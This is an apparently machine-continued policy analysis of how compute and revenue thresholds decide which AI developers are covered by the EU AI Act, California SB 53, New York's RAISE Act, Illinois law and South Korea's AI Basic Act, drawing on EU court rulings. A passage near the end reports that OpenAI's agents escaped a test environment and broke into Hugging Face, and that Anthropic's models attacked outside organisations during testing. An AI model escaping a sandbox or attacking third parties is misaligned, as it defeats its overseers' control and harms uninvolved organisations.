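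A rough outside estimate may not show whether a modification used more than a third of the original model's compute. Suppose a research group estimates the original compute at 3.8 × 10^25 but could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. A third of the original could then be anywhere from 4.2 × 10^24 to 3.8 × 10^25, and a modification of 5 × 10^24 falls inside that range. The guidelines allow a 30% margin of error for a provider's own estimates, but they don't specify how accurate a modifier's estimate of someone else's model must be before the fallback stops applying.

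### Modifications that the rule misses

A company could push a model over the systemic-risk threshold without becoming a provider. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and another company adds 2 × 10^24. The total of 1.1 × 10^25 is over the threshold, but the second company isn't a provider because it added less than a third of the original compute. Neither company would automatically have systemic-risk duties, although a developer that did all the training itself would. The same could happen with any model originally trained with between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP.

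A company could fine-tune a model to ignore its safeguards with a tiny fraction of the original compute. The European Commission could still treat that company as a provider, because the one-third test is only an indication of whether a modification significantly changed the systemic risk. But the Commission tells companies in its FAQ that they become providers "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute, and a company that relied on that would have reason to object to being treated as a provider.

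### Frontier developers in California

California's SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has trained or started to train a frontier model, and who has used or intends to use enough computing power to meet the 10^26 threshold (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, a database of AI laws). A developer can meet this definition without releasing the model, but it doesn't have to publish a transparency report until it deploys the model.

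A "large frontier developer" is one whose gross revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. They must also send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Developers that meet only the compute threshold must publish what the California State Assembly's analysis calls a high-level transparency report. They must also report critical safety incidents and may not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

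### Is a fine-tuner a frontier developer?

A start-up might take an open model that another developer trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tune it with another 10^22 to answer dentists' questions. SB 53's definitions can be read either as covering the start-up or as not covering it.

On the broad reading, the start-up is a frontier developer. The Act counts computing for "the original training run" and for any fine-tuning the developer applies to "a preceding foundation model", and it doesn't require the preceding model to be the developer's own. The fine-tuned model's total is then slightly above 2 × 10^26, and the start-up counts as having trained it. Jeffrey Glassman's law firm article, *California's SB 53*, gives this reading weak support. It describes the Act as targeting companies with over $500 million in revenue that train, fine-tune or deploy a frontier model, but it doesn't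 analyse the wording, and the Act's definition of a frontier developer doesn't mention deployment.

On the narrow reading, the start-up is not a frontier developer because a frontier developer must itself have "used" the computing power, and the start-up used only 10^22 operations. The legislature's findings mention a wish to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The California Legislature's official bill analysis, *Artificial intelligence models*, quotes an argument that the bill applies only to companies that have spent hundreds of millions of dollars training a model above the threshold. Lawyers can cite such an argument as evidence of what legislators understood, but it carries less weight than the statute's text.

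The narrow reading seems stronger. If a fine-tuner could count the original developer's compute as its own, the computing power condition would exclude nobody who had trained a frontier model in any way. Courts usually avoid interpretations that leave part of a statute with no effect.

But under the narrow reading, a frontier model can have no frontier developer. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and an unrelated company adds 2 × 10^25, the total exceeds 10^26, but neither company used that much itself. The broad reading would cover the second company. A court could take a middle course and count the original run only if the later training was substantial. California's vetoed SB 1047 set the threshold for later training at 3 × 10^25 operations, but SB 53 has no such figure.

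The broad reading would impose little on any one company. The dental start-up would have to publish the routine transparency report and report any critical safety incidents. But if every fine-tuner of an open frontier model did the same, the state would receive many nearly identical reports about one underlying model.

### Revenue, with affiliates

The revenue test is easy to apply, since companies know their revenue and auditors often check it. The Act counts revenue from any source, so a supermarket chain with $20 billion in sales that trained a model using more than 10^26 operations would be a large frontier developer, even if it had never sold any AI.

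An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it or shares an owner with it. A company therefore can't avoid the test by moving its AI laboratory into a subsidiary with no income. Investors without control don't count as affiliates, however much they have invested. The Act doesn't define control, so a shareholder with 40% of the votes and a decisive say over the budget could be hard to classify.

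The test uses the previous year's revenue. A start-up whose revenue rises from $100 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027 doesn't become a large developer until January 2028. Revenue in this industry can grow that fast, so a company might release several important models before the heavier duties apply.

A revenue threshold also excludes companies funded by investors rather than sales. A laboratory that has raised $3 billion and sold almost nothing is not a "large frontier developer", although it is well-resourced by any ordinary standard. When the state's Department of Technology reviews the definitions, it must consider whether the term still applies to "well-resourced" developers.

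New York's original test would have covered such a laboratory. It applied to developers that had spent more than $5 million on a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended RAISE Act uses California's revenue test instead. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* concludes that this narrows the class of large developers. The change replaces a measure of spending on the activity the law regulates with something closer to a measure of who can afford to comply.

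### New York, Illinois and South Korea

The definitions in New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) repeat California's almost word for word, so the fine-tuner's position can be read in the same two ways there. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers companies that only use, host, license or build applications on other developers' models to be outside New York's law. On that view, most AI customers aren't covered, but the firm's list doesn't mention fine-tuning.

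New York differs from California in its exemptions. The amended Act, as published by the New York State Senate, doesn't apply to Empire AI, a research consortium, or to accredited colleges and universities in the state insofar as they are doing academic research on AI. The exemption wouldn't cover a commercial product from a university laboratory, or research at a Massachusetts university whose model was running in New York. The Act's definition of a person also includes only nongovernmental organisations, so a federal laboratory can't be a frontier developer. California's definitions contain no university exemption. A large university can have more than $500 million in revenue, so one that trained a model above the threshold might be a large frontier developer there.

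In practice, New York's law mainly affects large developers, because its civil penalties section mentions only them. They face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A smaller frontier developer must publish a transparency report, but the civil penalties section doesn't cover failure to do so, and the Act gives private individuals no right to sue.

Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, reproduced by Public.Law, large developers must also have a disclosure statement on file before they may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement names the developer, its main owners and three contacts, and the developer must renew it every two years or when the details change. Large developers share the cost of running the regulator's office, and failing to file can cost $1,000 a day. The office will publish a list of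 the companies that have filed, which New York City's hiring law does not provide for. A journalist who knows that a developer has trained a very large model can therefore at least check whether it is listed.

Illinois uses the same compute and revenue tests. The revenue test has the most serious consequences there because only developers with more than $500 million in revenue will need annual audits.

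South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Its enforcement decree sets a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP for safety duties, but a system must also meet criteria on how advanced it is and how seriously it could affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. These safety duties don't depend on the company's revenue. Size matters for a different purpose, which is deciding which foreign companies must appoint a representative in the country. A company without an office in South Korea must do so if it meets any one of three tests:

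- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (roughly $700 million) in the previous year;
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (roughly $7 million);
- an average of at least a million users a day in South Korea during the last three months of the year.

The EU's requirement to appoint a representative applies to companies of any size. A three-person company in Singapore that sells a general-purpose model in Europe needs a representative there, unless it qualifies for the open-source exemption. The Korean rule exempts companies that small, but it covers services that earn very little if they have enough users.

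### Regulating the developer instead of the model

Under the American state laws, revenue matters only after a company has trained a large enough model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that the law should instead start with the company and cover the largest developers. A legislature could identify them by, for example, their annual spending on AI research and development. The duties would then concern the company's activities as a whole.

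Many of the risks at an AI developer aren't tied to a single model. Spies may steal its research methods, or staff may give an unreleased model too much access to internal systems. Banking regulators already supervise a large bank as an institution, as well as checking particular products. A rule based on company spending would also not cover start-ups and academic researchers, so they wouldn't each need a special exemption.

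SB 53 requires OpenAI's safety framework to cover its frontier models, and by Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-5 probably isn't one. A company-based rule could cover GPT-5 because OpenAI made it. A spending threshold may also stay useful for longer than a threshold based on a single training run, since Epoch thinks OpenAI's spending on research compute rose while its final training run shrank.

The California Report warns that size thresholds miss small but capable developers such as DeepSeek. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending measure handles this better than headcount, but it doesn't remove the problem. At $2 per chip-hour, pre-training DeepSeek-V3 would have cost about $5.3 million. DeepSeek must have spent much more than that on research overall, but a spending threshold designed for OpenAI would probably still be far above DeepSeek's total.

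DeepSeek is a poor argument for compute thresholds, though, because V3's training compute was below both the European and the American ones. It is a better argument for capability tests, or for a power like the Commission's to designate individual models. California's legislators recognised the gap when they passed SB 53, finding that models from smaller companies may pose a significant catastrophic risk in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

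Company-based and model-based thresholds suit different duties. Rules on security, internal use and whistleblowers concern how a company operates, so the size of its AI programme is a sensible basis for applying them. An evaluation of whether a model can help someone build a weapon concerns that model, whoever made it. The state laws instead apply their heavier duties only to developers with both a large model and high revenue, so a developer can avoid those duties by falling short on either. A law that covered large companies and, separately, any company with a sufficiently dangerous model would miss fewer cases, but it would need a workable capability test.

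### Five companies compared

The companies in this table are invented, and all of them sell in Europe, the three American states and South Korea. The state column describes California's law now and the laws of New York and Illinois from 1 January 2027. For South Korea, the table covers only the safety duties.

| Company and role | Training compute (FLOP) | Revenue last year | EU | California, New York and Illinois | South Korea |
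|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** trains its own model | 3 × 10^26 | $4 billion | Provider, with systemic risk presumed | Large frontier developer | Covered if the system meets the other criteria |
| **B** trains its own model with $3 billion from investors | 1.5 × 10^26 | $40 million | Provider, with systemic risk presumed | Frontier developer, with lighter duties | Covered if the system meets the other criteria |
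| **C** modifies another company's model, which took 3.8 × 10^25 | Adds 5 × 10^24 | $900 million | Not a provider if it can learn or estimate the original figure; otherwise a provider with systemic-risk duties | Not covered | Not covered |
| **D** fine-tunes an open model, which took 2 × 10^26 | Adds 10^22 | $3 million | Not a provider | Not covered on the narrow reading; frontier developer on the broad one | Unclear, because the threshold refers to the system's cumulative compute |
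| **E** trains a very efficient model, as capable as A's, and releases it as open source | 5 × 10^24 | $80 million | Provider, with open-source exemptions unless the Commission designates the model | Not covered | Not covered |

A takeover would change some of these results. If A bought B, B would immediately become a large frontier developer, because A's revenue from the previous year would count towards B's total. If A bought E instead, the state laws would still not cover E's model, because the laws combine affiliates' revenue but not the compute of their separate models.

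## Who decides borderline cases

Company E's efficient model will probably escape the EU's systemic-risk duties unless the European Commission notices and designates it. The Commission also decides whether to exempt a model above 10^25 FLOP when its provider argues for an exemption. Officials in California, New York and Illinois can neither designate nor exempt models. A developer there determines for itself whether it has passed 10^26 FLOP, and the state's attorney general can sue later if the developer acted on a wrong answer.

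Article 52 of the AI Act sets out most of the European procedure, and general EU law supplies the final step.

| Step | Who starts it | Time limit | Who has to make the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | Provider | Two weeks after the model qualifies, or after it becomes known that it will | Provider |
| Rebuttal | Provider | Together with the notification | Provider |
| Decision on the rebuttal | Commission | None in Article 52 | Provider |
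| Designation | Commission, alone or after an alert from its scientific panel | None in Article 52 | Commission |
| Reassessment of a designation | Provider | At the earliest six months after the decision | Provider, with new reasons |
| Court action | Provider | About two months after the decision | Provider |

### When a developer knows

The two-week notification period can start before the model has used 10^25 operations. At 40% utilisation, the 16,384 chips Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B would have passed 10^25 on the 18th day of a run of about 68 days. If the period started only at that point, a developer with the same plan could wait until day 32 to notify. But a company booking that many chips for ten weeks would know beforehand how much computation it planned to do, and the same point about planning appears in one of the Act's recitals.

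Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer is usually certain enough one to three weeks before the final pre-training run begins, which would put the deadline between one week before the run starts and one week after.

One proposal is for the developer to send three notifications: the first when it decides how to allocate its chips, typically three to four weeks before training, the second when training ends, and the third when the model is final. The first would state the length of the training run, the number and type of chips, their expected utilisation and the model's basic design, so that the Commission could check the estimate of compute.

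The study calls for the first notice three to four weeks ahead, but it expects developers to be certain only one to three weeks ahead. A developer could reasonably reply that Article 52 does not yet oblige it to notify.

The regulator also learns little about a model's dangers from an early notice, because the model doesn't exist yet. The notice mainly gives the regulator time to prepare. If setting up an evaluation takes four weeks, the regulator needs notice at least four weeks before the model is finished.

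The rule is hardest to apply to a plan that falls just short of the threshold. Suppose a developer plans to use 9 × 10^24 operations and decides, after seeing the first results, to add another 1.5 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning. The developer doesn't know that the model will cross the threshold until it makes that decision, and the extra training might finish before the two weeks end. The original plan was also only an estimate, and with the 30% error that the Commission tolerates, the true figure could have been as high as 1.17 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues want the Commission to clarify what counts as reasonable certainty. They also note that some developers now train models continuously or in many stages, which leaves no obvious starting date to count back from.

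### Arguing that a large model is harmless

A provider may send "sufficiently substantiated arguments" with its notification to show that its model is an exception whose specific characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, it must reject them, and the model remains classified as one with systemic risk.

A provider's best argument against the presumption is probably that its model is less capable than its compute suggests, as Meta could argue for Llama 3.1 405B. The provider could also point to its safeguards, but the presumption concerns what a model can do, and fine-tuning can often remove safeguards.

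Early notification makes rebuttal harder. If a provider has to notify the Commission and submit its arguments around the start of training, it has no test results for the finished model. It could offer forecasts or results from smaller models, but these are weak evidence that the model will turn out harmless. The second notification that Erben and colleagues propose would let the provider submit better evidence, but Article 52 doesn't mention one.

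Models that have fallen behind are another problem. Under *Article 52*, in the European Commission's official online text, a request for reassessment must give objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. But *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*, on ai-act-law.eu, shows that this right belongs to providers whose models the Commission designated under the article's fourth paragraph. On a literal reading, a provider whose model entered the class through the compute presumption has no right to request reassessment, even years later when the model is far behind the best. The Commission could still agree to reassess the model, and would have good reason to if it were short of staff.

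### Finding the dangerous small model

The scientific panel that can alert the Commission to a dangerous model below 10^25 FLOP has 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The Commission decides whether to designate the model.

First, the Commission has to learn of the model. In principle, the provider of a small model must also notify the Commission if the model has high-impact capabilities, because Article 52 refers to the capabilities themselves and not only to compute. But there is no official test for whether a model matches the most advanced ones, so it would be hard to fault a provider for not notifying. The Commission would more likely learn of such a model from published test scores, the panel, or the complaint and whistleblower tools it opened in August 2026.

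The Commission needs evidence to decide a borderline case, and the provider holds much of it. The Commission can demand documents and run its own evaluations. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that access alone is not enough, because providers still partly set their own criteria for what counts as "frontier" and when a model has been tested enough. Providers report their test results but don't have to disclose these criteria. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the criteria visible without prescribing them, which would help the Commission compare a small model from one company with a large one from another.

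### The first four months of enforcement

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, began enforcing these rules on 2 August 2026. Its first formal step was to request information from providers. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such companies, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent the requests on 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, which seems to be when the Commission publicly confirmed the requests.

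Mondaq describes two sets of requests, one about safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release, and another to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the office. The Commission didn't name the recipients, but in October cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reported that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about attacks by their models.

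As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced any designation under Article 52, announced any decision on a rebuttal, or published the list of systemic-risk models that the article requires. Providers may still have tried to rebut the presumption, because Article 52 requires the Commission to publish only the list. Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions, so the AI Office must already have a working view of which providers these are. Publishing the list, which may leave out trade secrets, would let competitors and researchers point out missing models.

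The first serious dispute may be about when the EU AI Act starts to cover a model, rather than about compute. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's models had also attacked outside organisations during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating both companies, and that the incidents raise doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, attributes the doubt to the Act's exclusion of research models and its focus on models placed on the market.

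The Commission can reasonably point to Article 52, under which a provider is expected to notify it before training has finished. That would make little sense if the Act did not apply before release. But the argument is stronger for a model the provider intends to sell than for one it built only for internal experiments.

Staffing will limit how many borderline cases the office can examine. Its evaluation unit has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If about 70 models are now above the 10^25 threshold, as the earlier extrapolation suggests, the unit has roughly one person for every two models. That ratio doesn't count the work of finding dangerous models below the threshold.

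A threshold based on user numbers led to a public decision sooner. On 31 August, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act because it had more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, as National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act* reports. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties. The decision concerns the service's reach and doesn't settle the status of any model behind it.

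### Self-classification in the American states

California's SB 53 doesn't require developers to notify the state when they cross 10^26 operations, so a developer that thinks it is covered publishes the required documents. Only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois rely on their attorneys general in a similar way.

A judge may therefore give the first official answer to a question about coverage, years after the training run. Suppose a developer leaves privately generated training data out of its total and gets 9.2 × 10^25, as in the earlier example. It can't ask the state to confirm the method, whereas an American importer can get a binding ruling from Customs before shipping anything. If the attorney general disagrees with the count, the state has to find out how the developer made it and persuade a court that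 it was wrong.

Cautious developers may simply comply, because the routine transparency report costs little. Illinois's annual audit costs more, so a large developer near the threshold will have a stronger reason to prefer the lower count there. As with New York City's hiring law, outsiders may never learn how a developer reached its conclusion.

The states have one advantage in cases like the Hugging Face attack, because their definitions can cover a developer before it releases a model. But Huxiu notes that the states regulate the stages before deployment mostly through assessments of internal use and, in Illinois, audits.

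### Zalando and the uncounted shoppers

No court has yet ruled on a training-compute threshold, but the EU's General Court has decided two disputes about numerical thresholds for digital companies. The first was about how to count users. Zalando, a German online fashion shop, sells its own stock and also lets other sellers offer goods through its Partner Programme. In April 2023 the Commission designated it a very large online platform, a status that begins at 45 million monthly users, after counting more than 83 million.

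Zalando answered that only the Partner Programme made it a "platform", because a shop that sells its own goods isn't hosting anybody else's information. It estimated the relevant number of users at about 30 million from the value of the partners' sales.

The court accepted the first half of this argument in September 2025 but still dismissed the case. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal against the designation* (2025), the law counts people exposed to the partners' information, whether or not they bought anything. Some products had a single page for Zalando and its partners, and shoppers learned who the seller was only after choosing a size. Zalando couldn't separate the people who had seen partners' offers from those who hadn't, so the Commission could treat all 83 million as exposed.

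The court also rejected Zalando's claim that the rules were too uncertain. Zalando told Euronews (2025) that it would appeal and complained that the law applies unevenly without a common counting method.

The ruling would help the Commission against a developer with poor records. Suppose a developer's own logs show 1.3 × 10^25 operations, but it says 30% of them went to discarded experiments, which would bring the total down to 9.1 × 10^24. If the developer can't show which operations were which, the Commission could argue, as it did against Zalando, that all of them count. The complaint about the missing method would also be weaker, because the Commission has published formulas for compute and a list of what to leave out.

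The argument would have limits, because the 83 million were people who had used the site, whereas a cloud company's records of chip-hours show only the most computation a developer could have done. Treating that maximum as the actual total would go well beyond the ruling. The court's higher figure was also nearly twice the threshold, so the judges didn't have to decide what happens when the threshold falls within a total's margin of error.

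The court's defence of the 45 million user threshold is the part of its reasoning that applies least to training compute. It reasoned that a marketplace of that size can spread dangerous or illegal products to a significant part of the population. Training compute doesn't have the direct link to harm that user numbers have through exposure. The Commission would therefore need evidence that compute still predicts dangerous capabilities to defend the 10^25 FLOP threshold as proportionate, and that evidence weakens every year as algorithms improve.

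A developer might also dispute what counts as one model. In July 2026 the General Court ruled that Apple's App Store is a single service, even though Apple runs versions for different devices, because they all connect developers with users (Xinhua, *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act*, 2026). That reasoning would help the Commission only a little with models, because the compute count depends on whether two versions share training, not on whether they serve the same purpose.

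### ByteDance and the high bar for rebuttal

The second case, under the Digital Markets Act, is a closer parallel because the AI Act's rebuttal clause uses much of that law's wording. The Digital Markets Act puts competition duties on very large digital companies, which it calls gatekeepers, and presumes that a company is one if it meets certain numerical thresholds. For ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, the disputed threshold was a worldwide value of at least €75 billion. Its EU turnover was below the alternative threshold of €7.5 billion a year.

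ByteDance notified the Commission in July 2023 and argued that the numbers were misleading. It said that most of its value came from its business in China, that many TikTok users also used rival networks, and that competitors had copied its short videos. The Commission rejected these arguments and designated the company that September.

The General Court upheld the decision in July 2024. Wolters Kluwer's *Take a Big Basket, Everyone Looks Small* explains that the court required arguments that cast doubt on the presumption with "a high degree of plausibility". The court found that the Commission was wrong to dismiss ByteDance's point about value as irrelevant, since a company may try to show that its worldwide value is a poor guide to its prospects in Europe. But ByteDance had not shown that it couldn't use money earned in China to strengthen its position in the EU. The fact that TikTok users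 also used rival networks didn't help ByteDance either, because people who already had Facebook and Instagram accounts would naturally keep them after joining TikTok.

ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. In October 2026 its adviser, Advocate General Biondi, recommended dismissing the appeal and endorsed the same standard. Schrepel (2026) writes in *The DMA’s first opinion, and the case law it walked past* that the standard requires more than doubts but less than near certainty, and that the opinion covers only part of the appeal. According to The Straits Times' *Setback for TikTok as EU court adviser backs gatekeeper label*, a judgment was expected in the following months, and the judges follow such opinions in about four out of five cases.

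If the standard survives, a provider that argues only that compute is a poor measure of risk will almost certainly lose, because that is an objection to the rule, not evidence about its model. But if test results showed that a particular model was weak, the Commission couldn't dismiss them as irrelevant, just as it should not have dismissed ByteDance's argument about its value.

The General Court relied on two words in the Digital Markets Act, "exceptionally" and "manifestly". The AI Act's rebuttal clause has only the first, which could favour providers. But the Digital Markets Act lets a company that raises serious doubts get a full market investigation before the final decision. Article 52 of the AI Act has no such second stage, so a provider has to demonstrate in its first submission that its model presents no systemic risk.

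Every service that reached that second stage has avoided designation, including Apple's iMessage and Microsoft's Bing, although a competitor has challenged the outcome for Microsoft. Samsung's browser avoided designation without an investigation. Companies can therefore rebut a presumption based on numbers. But these services already existed, so the Commission had market data on them, while a provider that notifies before training a model has no comparable data.

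The General Court also refused to consider evidence that ByteDance had not first given the Commission. If a court applied this rule strictly to AI, it would penalize a provider for omitting test results that the provider could not yet have had. The court would have good reason to relax the rule in that situation, or to expect the Commission to accept later submissions.

### Comparing the mistakes

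A fixed number is more predictable than designation. A developer that plans a run of 5 × 10^25 operations knows it will need security measures and a budget for evaluations. Company E can't know whether the Commission will designate its efficient model, trained with 5 × 10^24 operations, and may find out after release, when changing the model is expensive.

Under a presumption, the provider must comply while it disputes its status. ByteDance asked the court to suspend its designation, but the court refused in February 2024, according to Macfarlanes. The public is exposed to risk under designation, because the duties don't apply while the Commission gathers evidence. Court review is slow under both approaches. Zalando waited about two years and four months for its judgment, and ByteDance's case was still open more than three years after its designation. If frontier training compute grows fivefold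 a year, it increases about 45-fold in the time Zalando's case took, so hardly anyone might still be using a model by the time a court rules on its status.

The rules also differ in who has the burden of proof. In the EU, the burden is on the provider to show that a model above the threshold is harmless, and on the Commission to show that a model below it is dangerous. An American state has to prove in court that a developer miscounted its training compute. Proving that a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations is dangerous wouldn't help, because the state's frontier duties still wouldn't apply to it.

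Designation also leaves more room for political pressure. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) warned that enforcement could worsen already tense relations between the Commission and large American AI companies. European Interest's *Fashion retailer Zalando loses EU court battle* reports that, after the judgment, a Commission spokesperson answered American critics by pointing out that the same rules apply to European platforms. That defence is easy to make when one numerical threshold applies to everyone, but it would be harder if the Commission designated one small American or Chinese model and not a similar French one.

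Even with a fixed numerical threshold, the Commission can yield to pressure by accepting a weak rebuttal or by never designating any model. An American attorney general can likewise decline to sue a large local employer. Published reasons would make such favours easier to spot, but Article 52 requires the Commission to publish only the names of the models in the class, not why it excluded others.
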